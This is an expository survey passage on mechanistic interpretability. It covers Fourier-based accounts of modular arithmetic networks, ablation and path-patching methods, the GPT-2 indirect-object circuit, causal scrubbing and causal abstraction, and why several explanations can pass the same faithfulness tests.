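An example is $8 + 11$ modulo 15. Since 15 is 3 times 5, the sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine the answer. Modulo 3 the calculation is $2 + 2$, which gives 1. Modulo 5 it is $3 + 1$, which gives 4. The numbers below 15 that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and those that leave 4 after division by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. The answer is 4, the only number on both lists.

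Modulo 15, a wave with frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. These numbers form a coset, like the rearrangements that put object 5 in place 1. A neuron tuned to frequency 5 responds only to the remainder after division by 3.

This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, because they are prime, but it can work approximately. Modulo 113, a wave with frequency 14 repeats roughly every eight numbers, so in Nanda's network an answer that was off by 8 scored 0.998 at this frequency. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers spaced so that the wave changes little from one to the next an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and the right answer is the one number that scores highly at every frequency.

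This explains why so few frequencies are enough. The researchers proved that if a network's frequencies are random and equally weighted, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large. When they trained MLPs and transformers on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

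They also trained networks with one to four layers and found that nearly every neuron in the first layer received the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, both at the same frequency. In MLPs, replacing the neurons in every layer with fitted waves of this kind kept accuracy at 100%. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. In fully connected networks, He and colleagues likewise describe neurons with a single frequency whose input and output waves line up.

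Results for addition modulo 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11, also support the link to the theorem. Networks of every architecture tested tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide the modulus, so they were not applying the textbook theorem.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard way of searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. By this comparison, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one template. The template's weakness is that it requires very little, only a modest number of frequencies and neurons whose waves pick out sets containing the answer. It is hard to imagine a network that adds with a few waves and doesn't fit it. The template may even cover networks whose embeddings do not form circles, because a neuron can receive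 a clean wave from an embedding table that mixes several, but confirming this would require examining those networks.

### The same disc in both models

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which has the same two lead authors as that work, goes further. It compares the numbers entering the neurons in the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong's team had published.

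For each model, they took the neurons tuned to one frequency and plotted every pair $(a,b)$ along the two directions in which those neurons' inputs varied most. If a model added angles before this point, as the Clock does, all pairs with the same sum would land on one point on a circle. If it averaged the two numbers, the pairs would fill a disc, with pairs of nearly opposite numbers in the middle. They found a disc in both models, and the two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each.

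The explanation is short. Write $\theta_a$ for $w_k a$, $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, and $\phi$ for a neuron's phase, which shifts its waves along. If a neuron receives a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same phase, their sum is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}+\phi\Big).$$

The first cosine is the Pizza's factor without the absolute value. It appears whenever a network adds two waves with the same phase, whether or not its attention is constant. If the phases for $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the neurons carry more information and the points form the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc.

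The doughnut did appear in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Their neurons' activity hardly depended on $a-b$. This may be why Sager and colleagues, who also fed the two numbers in separately, found no Pizza in any of their networks that grokked.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the comparison on hundreds of newly trained networks, recording the input pair at which each neuron was most active. On a scale where identical distributions score 0, the results for constant and learned attention differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed from the side-by-side MLPs by about 0.2. The researchers concluded that the Clock circuit, although theoretically plausible, "does not occur naturally in practice".

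That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Their theorem rules out the Clock only by assuming that every neuron receives a plain sum of two waves, so the conclusion depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption. According to the appendices, some neurons in networks with learned attention also receive a wave of the kind the Clock requires. The researchers describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity, which suggests that these networks do only a small part of the Clock's multiplication.

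Zhong's measures still partly separate the two architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over every possible combination of inputs and answer, and rated the difference between constant and learned attention as very strong. The difference in distance irrelevance was much smaller. Neither measure sorted every network correctly.

*The Clock and the Pizza* examined networks trained modulo 59, so it did not cover Nanda's original network, which was trained modulo 113. That network doesn't look like a pure Pizza. If its neurons had passed on waves with the full Pizza factor, a plain wave in $a+b$ would have explained about 81% of the variance in each combination of neuron activations that the output layer uses. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%. This suggests that the network's output was close to the Clock formula, but it doesn't show what entered the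 neurons. A network could start from a disc and still remove most of the dependence on $a-b$ by the time it produces its logits.

### Multiplication in a different order

Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to learn a less interpretable algorithm than those trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, recounts that earlier researchers had found waves of all frequencies in the multiplication networks, without the few strong ones that had made addition readable.

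Nguyen trained the same architecture as Nanda's, with the same settings, to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. He then sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms before looking for waves. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero. A number's discrete logarithm is its position in this list, counting from 0. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their positions, 2 and 3, and looking up position 5, which holds 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding their positions modulo 6.

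The powers of 3 also run through all 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113. When the numbers were in their usual order, the embeddings had no key frequencies and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. Reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms revealed four key frequencies, and 496 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single one. Three of the four frequencies, 2, 8 and 56, divide 112 exactly. That fits the preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues reported, although one network is weak evidence.

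The earlier measurements correctly showed a dense spectrum when the numbers are in their usual order, but it was a mistake to infer that the algorithm was complicated. A Fourier transform finds only waves that are regular in the order the numbers are listed in, and multiplication has little to do with counting order. The same mistake could happen with any task whose natural order nobody has thought of.

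Like the first step of Nanda's analysis, Nguyen's evidence consists of regular patterns in the embeddings and neurons. It does not include the ablations that would show the network relies on them. He reports the same mechanism for ten primes, but for only about 80% of the random starting weights he tried modulo 113. How the remaining networks multiply is an open question.

### Wrong, incomplete or too specific?

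The case that the early accounts were wrong is strongest for their middle steps. An account that gets the beginning and end of an algorithm right but the middle wrong describes a different algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues said that networks multiply matrices, and two later teams found a procedure that gets the same result by tracking positions. Zhong and colleagues said that their Model B adds angles on a circle before its MLP layer, but the published model has a disc there instead of a circle. On this reading, the first researchers were too quick to explain the networks with familiar mathematics.

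Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the outputs of the neurons' nonlinear function, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to its inputs. Setting the negative part of a sum of waves to zero creates products of waves, so both fits can be good for the same neuron. The original account therefore seems incomplete because it leaves one operation undescribed.

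Lawrence Chan, who worked on both Nanda's paper and Chughtai's, seems to have seen the earlier account of modular addition as incomplete rather than wrong. He later joined Yip and colleagues in objecting that it left the MLP layer unexplained. They tried to fill this gap by studying a Pizza network, where they interpreted the layer as approximating an integral.

Zhong and colleagues had also left room for a third reading, in which the accounts are right at a particular level of description. They defined the Pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by the circuit that produces it, because the circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than their textbook version. On this reading, the Clock and Pizza formulas describe outputs, and McCracken's template is more general than either. Learning that both models pass through a disc therefore refutes neither formula.

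A more general description can remove any disagreement between accounts, so it matters what that description leaves out. The Pizza formula predicts that Model A will fail at particular values of $a-b$ when it has only one circle, but the template does not. Clock and Pizza therefore remain different accounts for predicting failures, even if one template covers both. The template is better than either at explaining why a network that adds modulo 113 needs only five frequencies.

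Later teams reproduced most of the original findings about modular addition, including waves at a few frequencies, neurons tuned to single frequencies, and logits that peak where the waves align. They disagreed mainly about how the network combines the two inputs, the step for which Nanda and colleagues had the least direct evidence. The correction was larger for rearrangements, because the new account describes a different method for computing the answer.

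How universal the networks look also depends on the level of description. Someone who has reverse-engineered one network for modular addition can reasonably expect the next to use waves, but would have to examine it to learn which frequencies it uses, how many, and how strongly its logits depend on the distance between the two numbers.

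## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

The formulas that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition fitted the network's activations well, but a network can contain a pattern without using it. To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers intervene by changing some activations as it runs, then check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

### Removing a component

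Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) survey the options in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The simplest replacement is zero. But if a head outputs much the same vector on every input, later layers may have come to depend on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the head's output. Adding random noise to the embeddings has a similar drawback, because it can push the activations far outside their usual range.

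Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps the rest, so the choice of reference inputs determines which information is lost. Resampling ablation instead uses the component's output on one other input. This keeps what the two inputs have in common, but it also adds information specific to the other input, which can push the network towards a different answer.

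The network that recognises multiples of nine by adding their digits shows the difference. On 738, its attention head passes a total of 18 to the MLP layer. Zero ablation changes the total to 0, mean ablation over all 999 inputs changes it to about 13.5, and resampling from 737 changes it to 17. All three change the network's answer from "yes" to "no". Resampling from 639 should change nothing, because its digits also add up to 18.

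### Patching and path patching

In activation patching, researchers run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, chosen to be similar but call for a different answer. Then they rerun the clean prompt with one activation copied from the corrupted run and let the later computation respond to the change. If the right answer becomes less likely, the original activation carried information that mattered for that answer. Researchers can also copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether it restores the clean prompt's answer.

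Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Edge patching is more precise, since it changes what one later component receives from the head and leaves the others alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a version called path patching. To measure the direct effect of head $h$ on a later head $r$, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original and the altered sentence and stored all activations.
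2. They ran the original again with $h$'s output taken from the altered sentence and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. MLP layers were free to respond. They recorded what $r$ would now receive.
3. They ran the original once more, gave $r$ the recorded input, and let everything after $r$ respond.

Freezing the other heads excludes any influence that $h$ has on $r$ through them.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

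Wang's team used path patching to explain how the language model GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the next word after openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable.

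The researchers kept the templates for their altered sentences but used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They computed averages for mean ablation separately for each template, so the averages preserved the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name was repeated.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 heads that together seem to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

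| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by looking back to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
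| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names to the output if the name movers are missing |

The researchers tested these roles separately. The name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

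The researchers also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass the name movers information about which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now scored above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored below. Reversing only the position changed the difference to −0.99. The formula $2.31p + 0.99t$ matched all the logit differences with an average error of 7% of the original difference. In this formula, $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. This is much better evidence than an ablation, because the explanation predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

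### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for evaluating the circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when every attention head outside $C$ is mean-ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56. But a circuit with only 13 of the heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of 0.1. The smaller circuit is therefore the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone.

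A faithful circuit can still be missing something. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. The omission shows up only if the researcher ablates that mechanism in the full model and the model still works. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike whichever part of the circuit is removed. For every set of heads $K$ in $C$, this should be small:

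$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$.

GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind. When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang's team tested only a sample. The gap was small for ten random subsets and for each group of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the team couldn't say what they had in common. The circuit is incomplete by the team's definition.

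Minimality rules out unnecessary parts. For each head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which this is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Without the set $K$, this test would wrongly reject a head that has a backup, because removing that head alone changes little. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference. Two of the backup heads passed by changing the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

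Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers intact throughout, so the 87% is for the 26 heads together with every MLP layer in the model. When they ablated all MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. They did not explain what those layers contribute, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which heads belong to a circuit. They would give the same scores even if every head's description were wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the descriptions too.

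The method tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable. If the head in the multiples-of-nine network passes on only the sum of the digits, its output on 738 should be interchangeable with its output on 639, 882 or any other number whose digits add up to 18. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on one of those numbers, chosen at random. If a component is supposed to be irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. The network should then perform as well as before, and any drop in performance means that the explanation leaves out a difference that matters.

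In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate claims about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. They applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether brackets are balanced.

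The full method treats each route from input to output separately, because a head may pass different information to different components. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical, as Miller and colleagues point out. It also can't penalise vagueness. The claim that the output depends on the whole network in some unspecified way explains nothing, yet it passes the test because it implies that no activations are interchangeable.

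### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should not change the answer. Researchers can also make a replacement that should change the answer, and predict what the new answer will be. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on an algorithm and on the matching parts of a network have matching effects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory and offer it as a foundation for finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details.

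Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it computes $a+b$ first and then adds $c$. The researcher believes certain activations hold the intermediate sum. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the explanation is right, the network should then add 3 and output 12.

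An output of 12 is encouraging, but it would also appear if the network added $b$ and $c$ first and the copied activations held $b+c$. The new total would then be $1 + 11$, which is also 12. The two inputs are a poor choice because each number in the second is exactly three more than the corresponding number in the first. Copying from (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the possibilities:

| What the copied activations hold | Output when copied from (4, 5, 6) | Output when copied from (4, 6, 9) |
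|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 9 |
| The final total | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

In general, let $x$ be the input being run and $s$ the input being copied from. Let $V$ be an intermediate value in the algorithm $A$, and $L$ the matching activations in the network $N$. The explanation requires that

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(x)$$

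for every pair of inputs. The left side is the network's output on $x$ with the activations at $L$ copied from the run on $s$, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the same substitution. When there are too many pairs to check, researchers can report the share that match in a sample.

Nanda and colleagues did not run an interchange intervention, which would have tested their explanation directly. A researcher could record the ten combinations of neuron activations that the output layer uses when the network adds 5 and 9, and copy only those into a run on 20 and 30. If their explanation is right, the answer should change from 50 to 14. The experiments on the S-inhibition heads came closer to this kind of test, because the researchers reversed a particular piece of information and the output reversed as predicted.

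Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers using this kind of test have to choose which matches between algorithm and network to try, and that they may miss a real structure if they try the wrong ones. A failed interchange may therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the intermediate sum is somewhere else in the network.

### How the method changes the score

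The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit came from one way of measuring faithfulness. According to Miller and colleagues, such a measurement involves six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to insert in their place, and whether to ablate at every word or only at certain words. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

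They then varied the choices for Wang's circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. When they ablated connections only at the words the explanation specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, even though this version matches the explanation most closely. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every word also lowered the scores.

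The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang's team used the first method, and Miller's team got substantially higher scores with the second.

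The scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can look faithful on average even if it doesn't reproduce what the model does on most of them.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One came from a study of how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resampling, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. With mean ablation, it was much higher. Resampling always brought in an athlete from a different sport, so it supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The researchers wanted to find where the recall happens and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

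### Comparing circuits with chance

It's hard to judge 87% without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria like Wang's into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One was the indirect-object circuit. Another, in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two came from smaller transformers, where one continues repeated sequences and the other predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

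Shi and colleagues devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the inputs. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path. They required it to matter more than at least 90% of such connections.

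| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The result for Python documentation is unclear because the main text counts the circuit as minimal, while an appendix says that fewer than half its connections are significant.

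These failures are less serious than they sound, because the equivalence test measures how often the circuit beats the model, not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every input fails it completely. The indirect-object circuit beat the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 10% or fewer. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no difference, and Shi's team did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

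They also made an easier comparison, with random circuits of various sizes. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its connections are far from arbitrary. However, the researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, and about half of those in the circuit that predicts a later year.

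Surprisingly, removing either GPT-2 circuit by replacing its activations with values from altered prompts did more damage than replacing activations throughout the model in the same way. This did not happen when activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

### Do two models share a circuit?

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that conclusions can also depend on how researchers compare circuits after extracting them. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each proof needed one logical rule or a combination of several. The researchers generated the proofs from fixed rules, varying the names and adding irrelevant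 premises, so they knew exactly what each task required.

They compared an ordinary version of the model with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. For each model they picked the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit, out of 1,024, and measured the overlap between the two sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of heads are identical and 0 if they share none. On proofs that both models got right, it was 0.666, or roughly eight shared heads out of ten, which might suggest that the models use much the same circuit.

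But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program had broken these ties by taking heads in numerical order. It therefore tended to choose the same heads in both models because of their numbering. When the researchers broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, less than one shared head on average. On proofs that the models narrowly got wrong, the overlap fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

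Sheng and Fu also sorted the connections into groups by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. In a separate analysis that produced no ties, the overlap between heads was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for heads chosen at random. These results remove the evidence that the models share a circuit, but they don't prove that the models work differently, since two networks can run the same algorithm on different heads.

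Another of their findings is better supported because it came from an intervention. In the sparse model, they took the circuits for combined proofs and ablated the parts that were absent from the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%.

### Can better specification fix this?

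Both Miller's team and Sheng and Fu recommend describing the procedure more precisely, and neither group concluded that researchers should stop testing circuits this way. Miller's team argue that different ablations often test for different things, so their results should differ.

A Tracr model that outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x shows how the choice of ablation can change the result. Its one active attention head receives information about the letters' positions. This information is the same for every input of a given length, so resampling leaves it intact, and the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, and which one a researcher wants depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

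This confusion affected how earlier researchers judged three automatic methods for finding circuits. All three methods were based on resampling, but the researchers scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none seemed to recover it fully. When Miller's team adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires, every method found it perfectly.

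Likewise, in GPT-2 small, mean ablation over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so Wang's circuit explains only how the model chooses between the names. Zero ablation is the better choice for also studying how the model decides to output a name.

This defence works well for the choice of what to insert, but it doesn't cover everything. Nobody breaks ties in numerical order to answer a particular question, so the overlap of 0.666 was an artefact. A precise description of the procedure would have let readers spot the problem, but it would not have made the figure meaningful. Standards are also unsettled, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes a unified framework for evaluating claims like these. Some failures occur even under the procedure the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues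 specified their model, sentences, ablation and measure in detail, and with all of those fixed they still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

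## Why several explanations can pass the same tests

Even when researchers fix every detail of a test, more than one explanation may pass it. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria rule out all other explanations, except those that differ from it only in ways the researcher has declared unimportant. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

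### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which checks whether only $a$ is 1 or only $b$ is.

Suppose a network has four hidden neurons that compute "a OR b", "only a", "only b" and "a AND b". Its output neuron adds the first three values, subtracts the fourth, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.

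| Input | a OR b | a AND b | only a | only b | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher sets the "only a" and "only b" neurons to zero. The totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, every answer is still right, and the researcher reports that the network uses OR and AND. A colleague sets the OR and AND neurons to zero, gets the same totals, and reports that the network uses "only a" and "only b". Each has found a small circuit that gives the same answers as the full network on all four inputs.

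Interchange interventions can separate the two readings. Run the network on (0, 1), but copy one or two neurons from a run on (0, 0):

| Neurons copied | Output if only OR and AND matter | Output if only "only a" and "only b" matter | Output of this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading is wrong about one of the three results. The network computes XOR twice, and either computation alone is enough to produce the right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases like this and distinguishes it from underspecification, where there is too little data to choose between explanations. More targeted interventions help with overdetermination, while the usual remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

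### Enumerating every candidate

To find out how many explanations can fit a trained network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example, which computes XOR perfectly, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

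The study tested two strategies for explaining a network. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang's team did with GPT-2 small. Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values.

For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux's team ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checking that the result fitted the readings of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all.

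For the algorithm-first strategy, the team listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. They tested two of them on the main example using interchange intervention, the test behind causal abstraction. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of assigning their intermediate values to neurons. In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas, and four passed.

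These counts are high partly because they treat explanations as different even when the differences are minor. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which matters little to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. They also list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and many of these hardly differ. In four of them, the first hidden layer computes "not both" and "neither", and the interpretations disagree only about what happens when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, a combination no input can produce. If such differences don't count, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

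The six explanations disagree about real inputs. One neuron in the first layer has a high activation when both inputs are 0, an intermediate one when a single input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. The neuron signals "not both" if the cut-off is low and "neither" if it is high. The test accepts either cut-off because it requires only that every neuron have just two values. An explanation in which this neuron counts the 1s would cover both readings, but the researchers considered only logic gates.

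As the team widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way of locating an algorithm.

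Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. But a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

### When the alignment map does the computing

Méloux's team assigned each intermediate value to whole neurons. In larger networks, researchers expect a value to be spread across many neurons, so they first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this conversion an alignment map, $\phi$. To intervene, a researcher applies $\phi$ to the activations, replaces some of the new coordinates with their values from another input, and converts the result back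 with $\phi^{-1}$. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's.

Sutter's team proved that if $\phi$ may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
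- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates roughly why. The claim being tested is that it computes $a+b$ first. Every input produces distinct activations, so $\phi$ can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activations, compute $a+b$, and store the result, 3, in one coordinate. When the researcher replaces that 3 with a 9, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to return some activations that make the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The test succeeds even if the network never computes $a+b$, because $\phi$ computes it instead.

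A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested Pythia language models of various sizes on the task of naming the indirect object. Their algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

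The linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinate axes, gave more plausible results. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose during training along with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. A linear map applies the same transformation to every input, so it can't store a separate answer for each one. It therefore succeeds mainly when the network already represents the value along particular directions. Even so, some linear maps scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests they too had learned part of it.

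Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of such a value in a pretrained large language model. But researchers had found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, so the assumption can fail.

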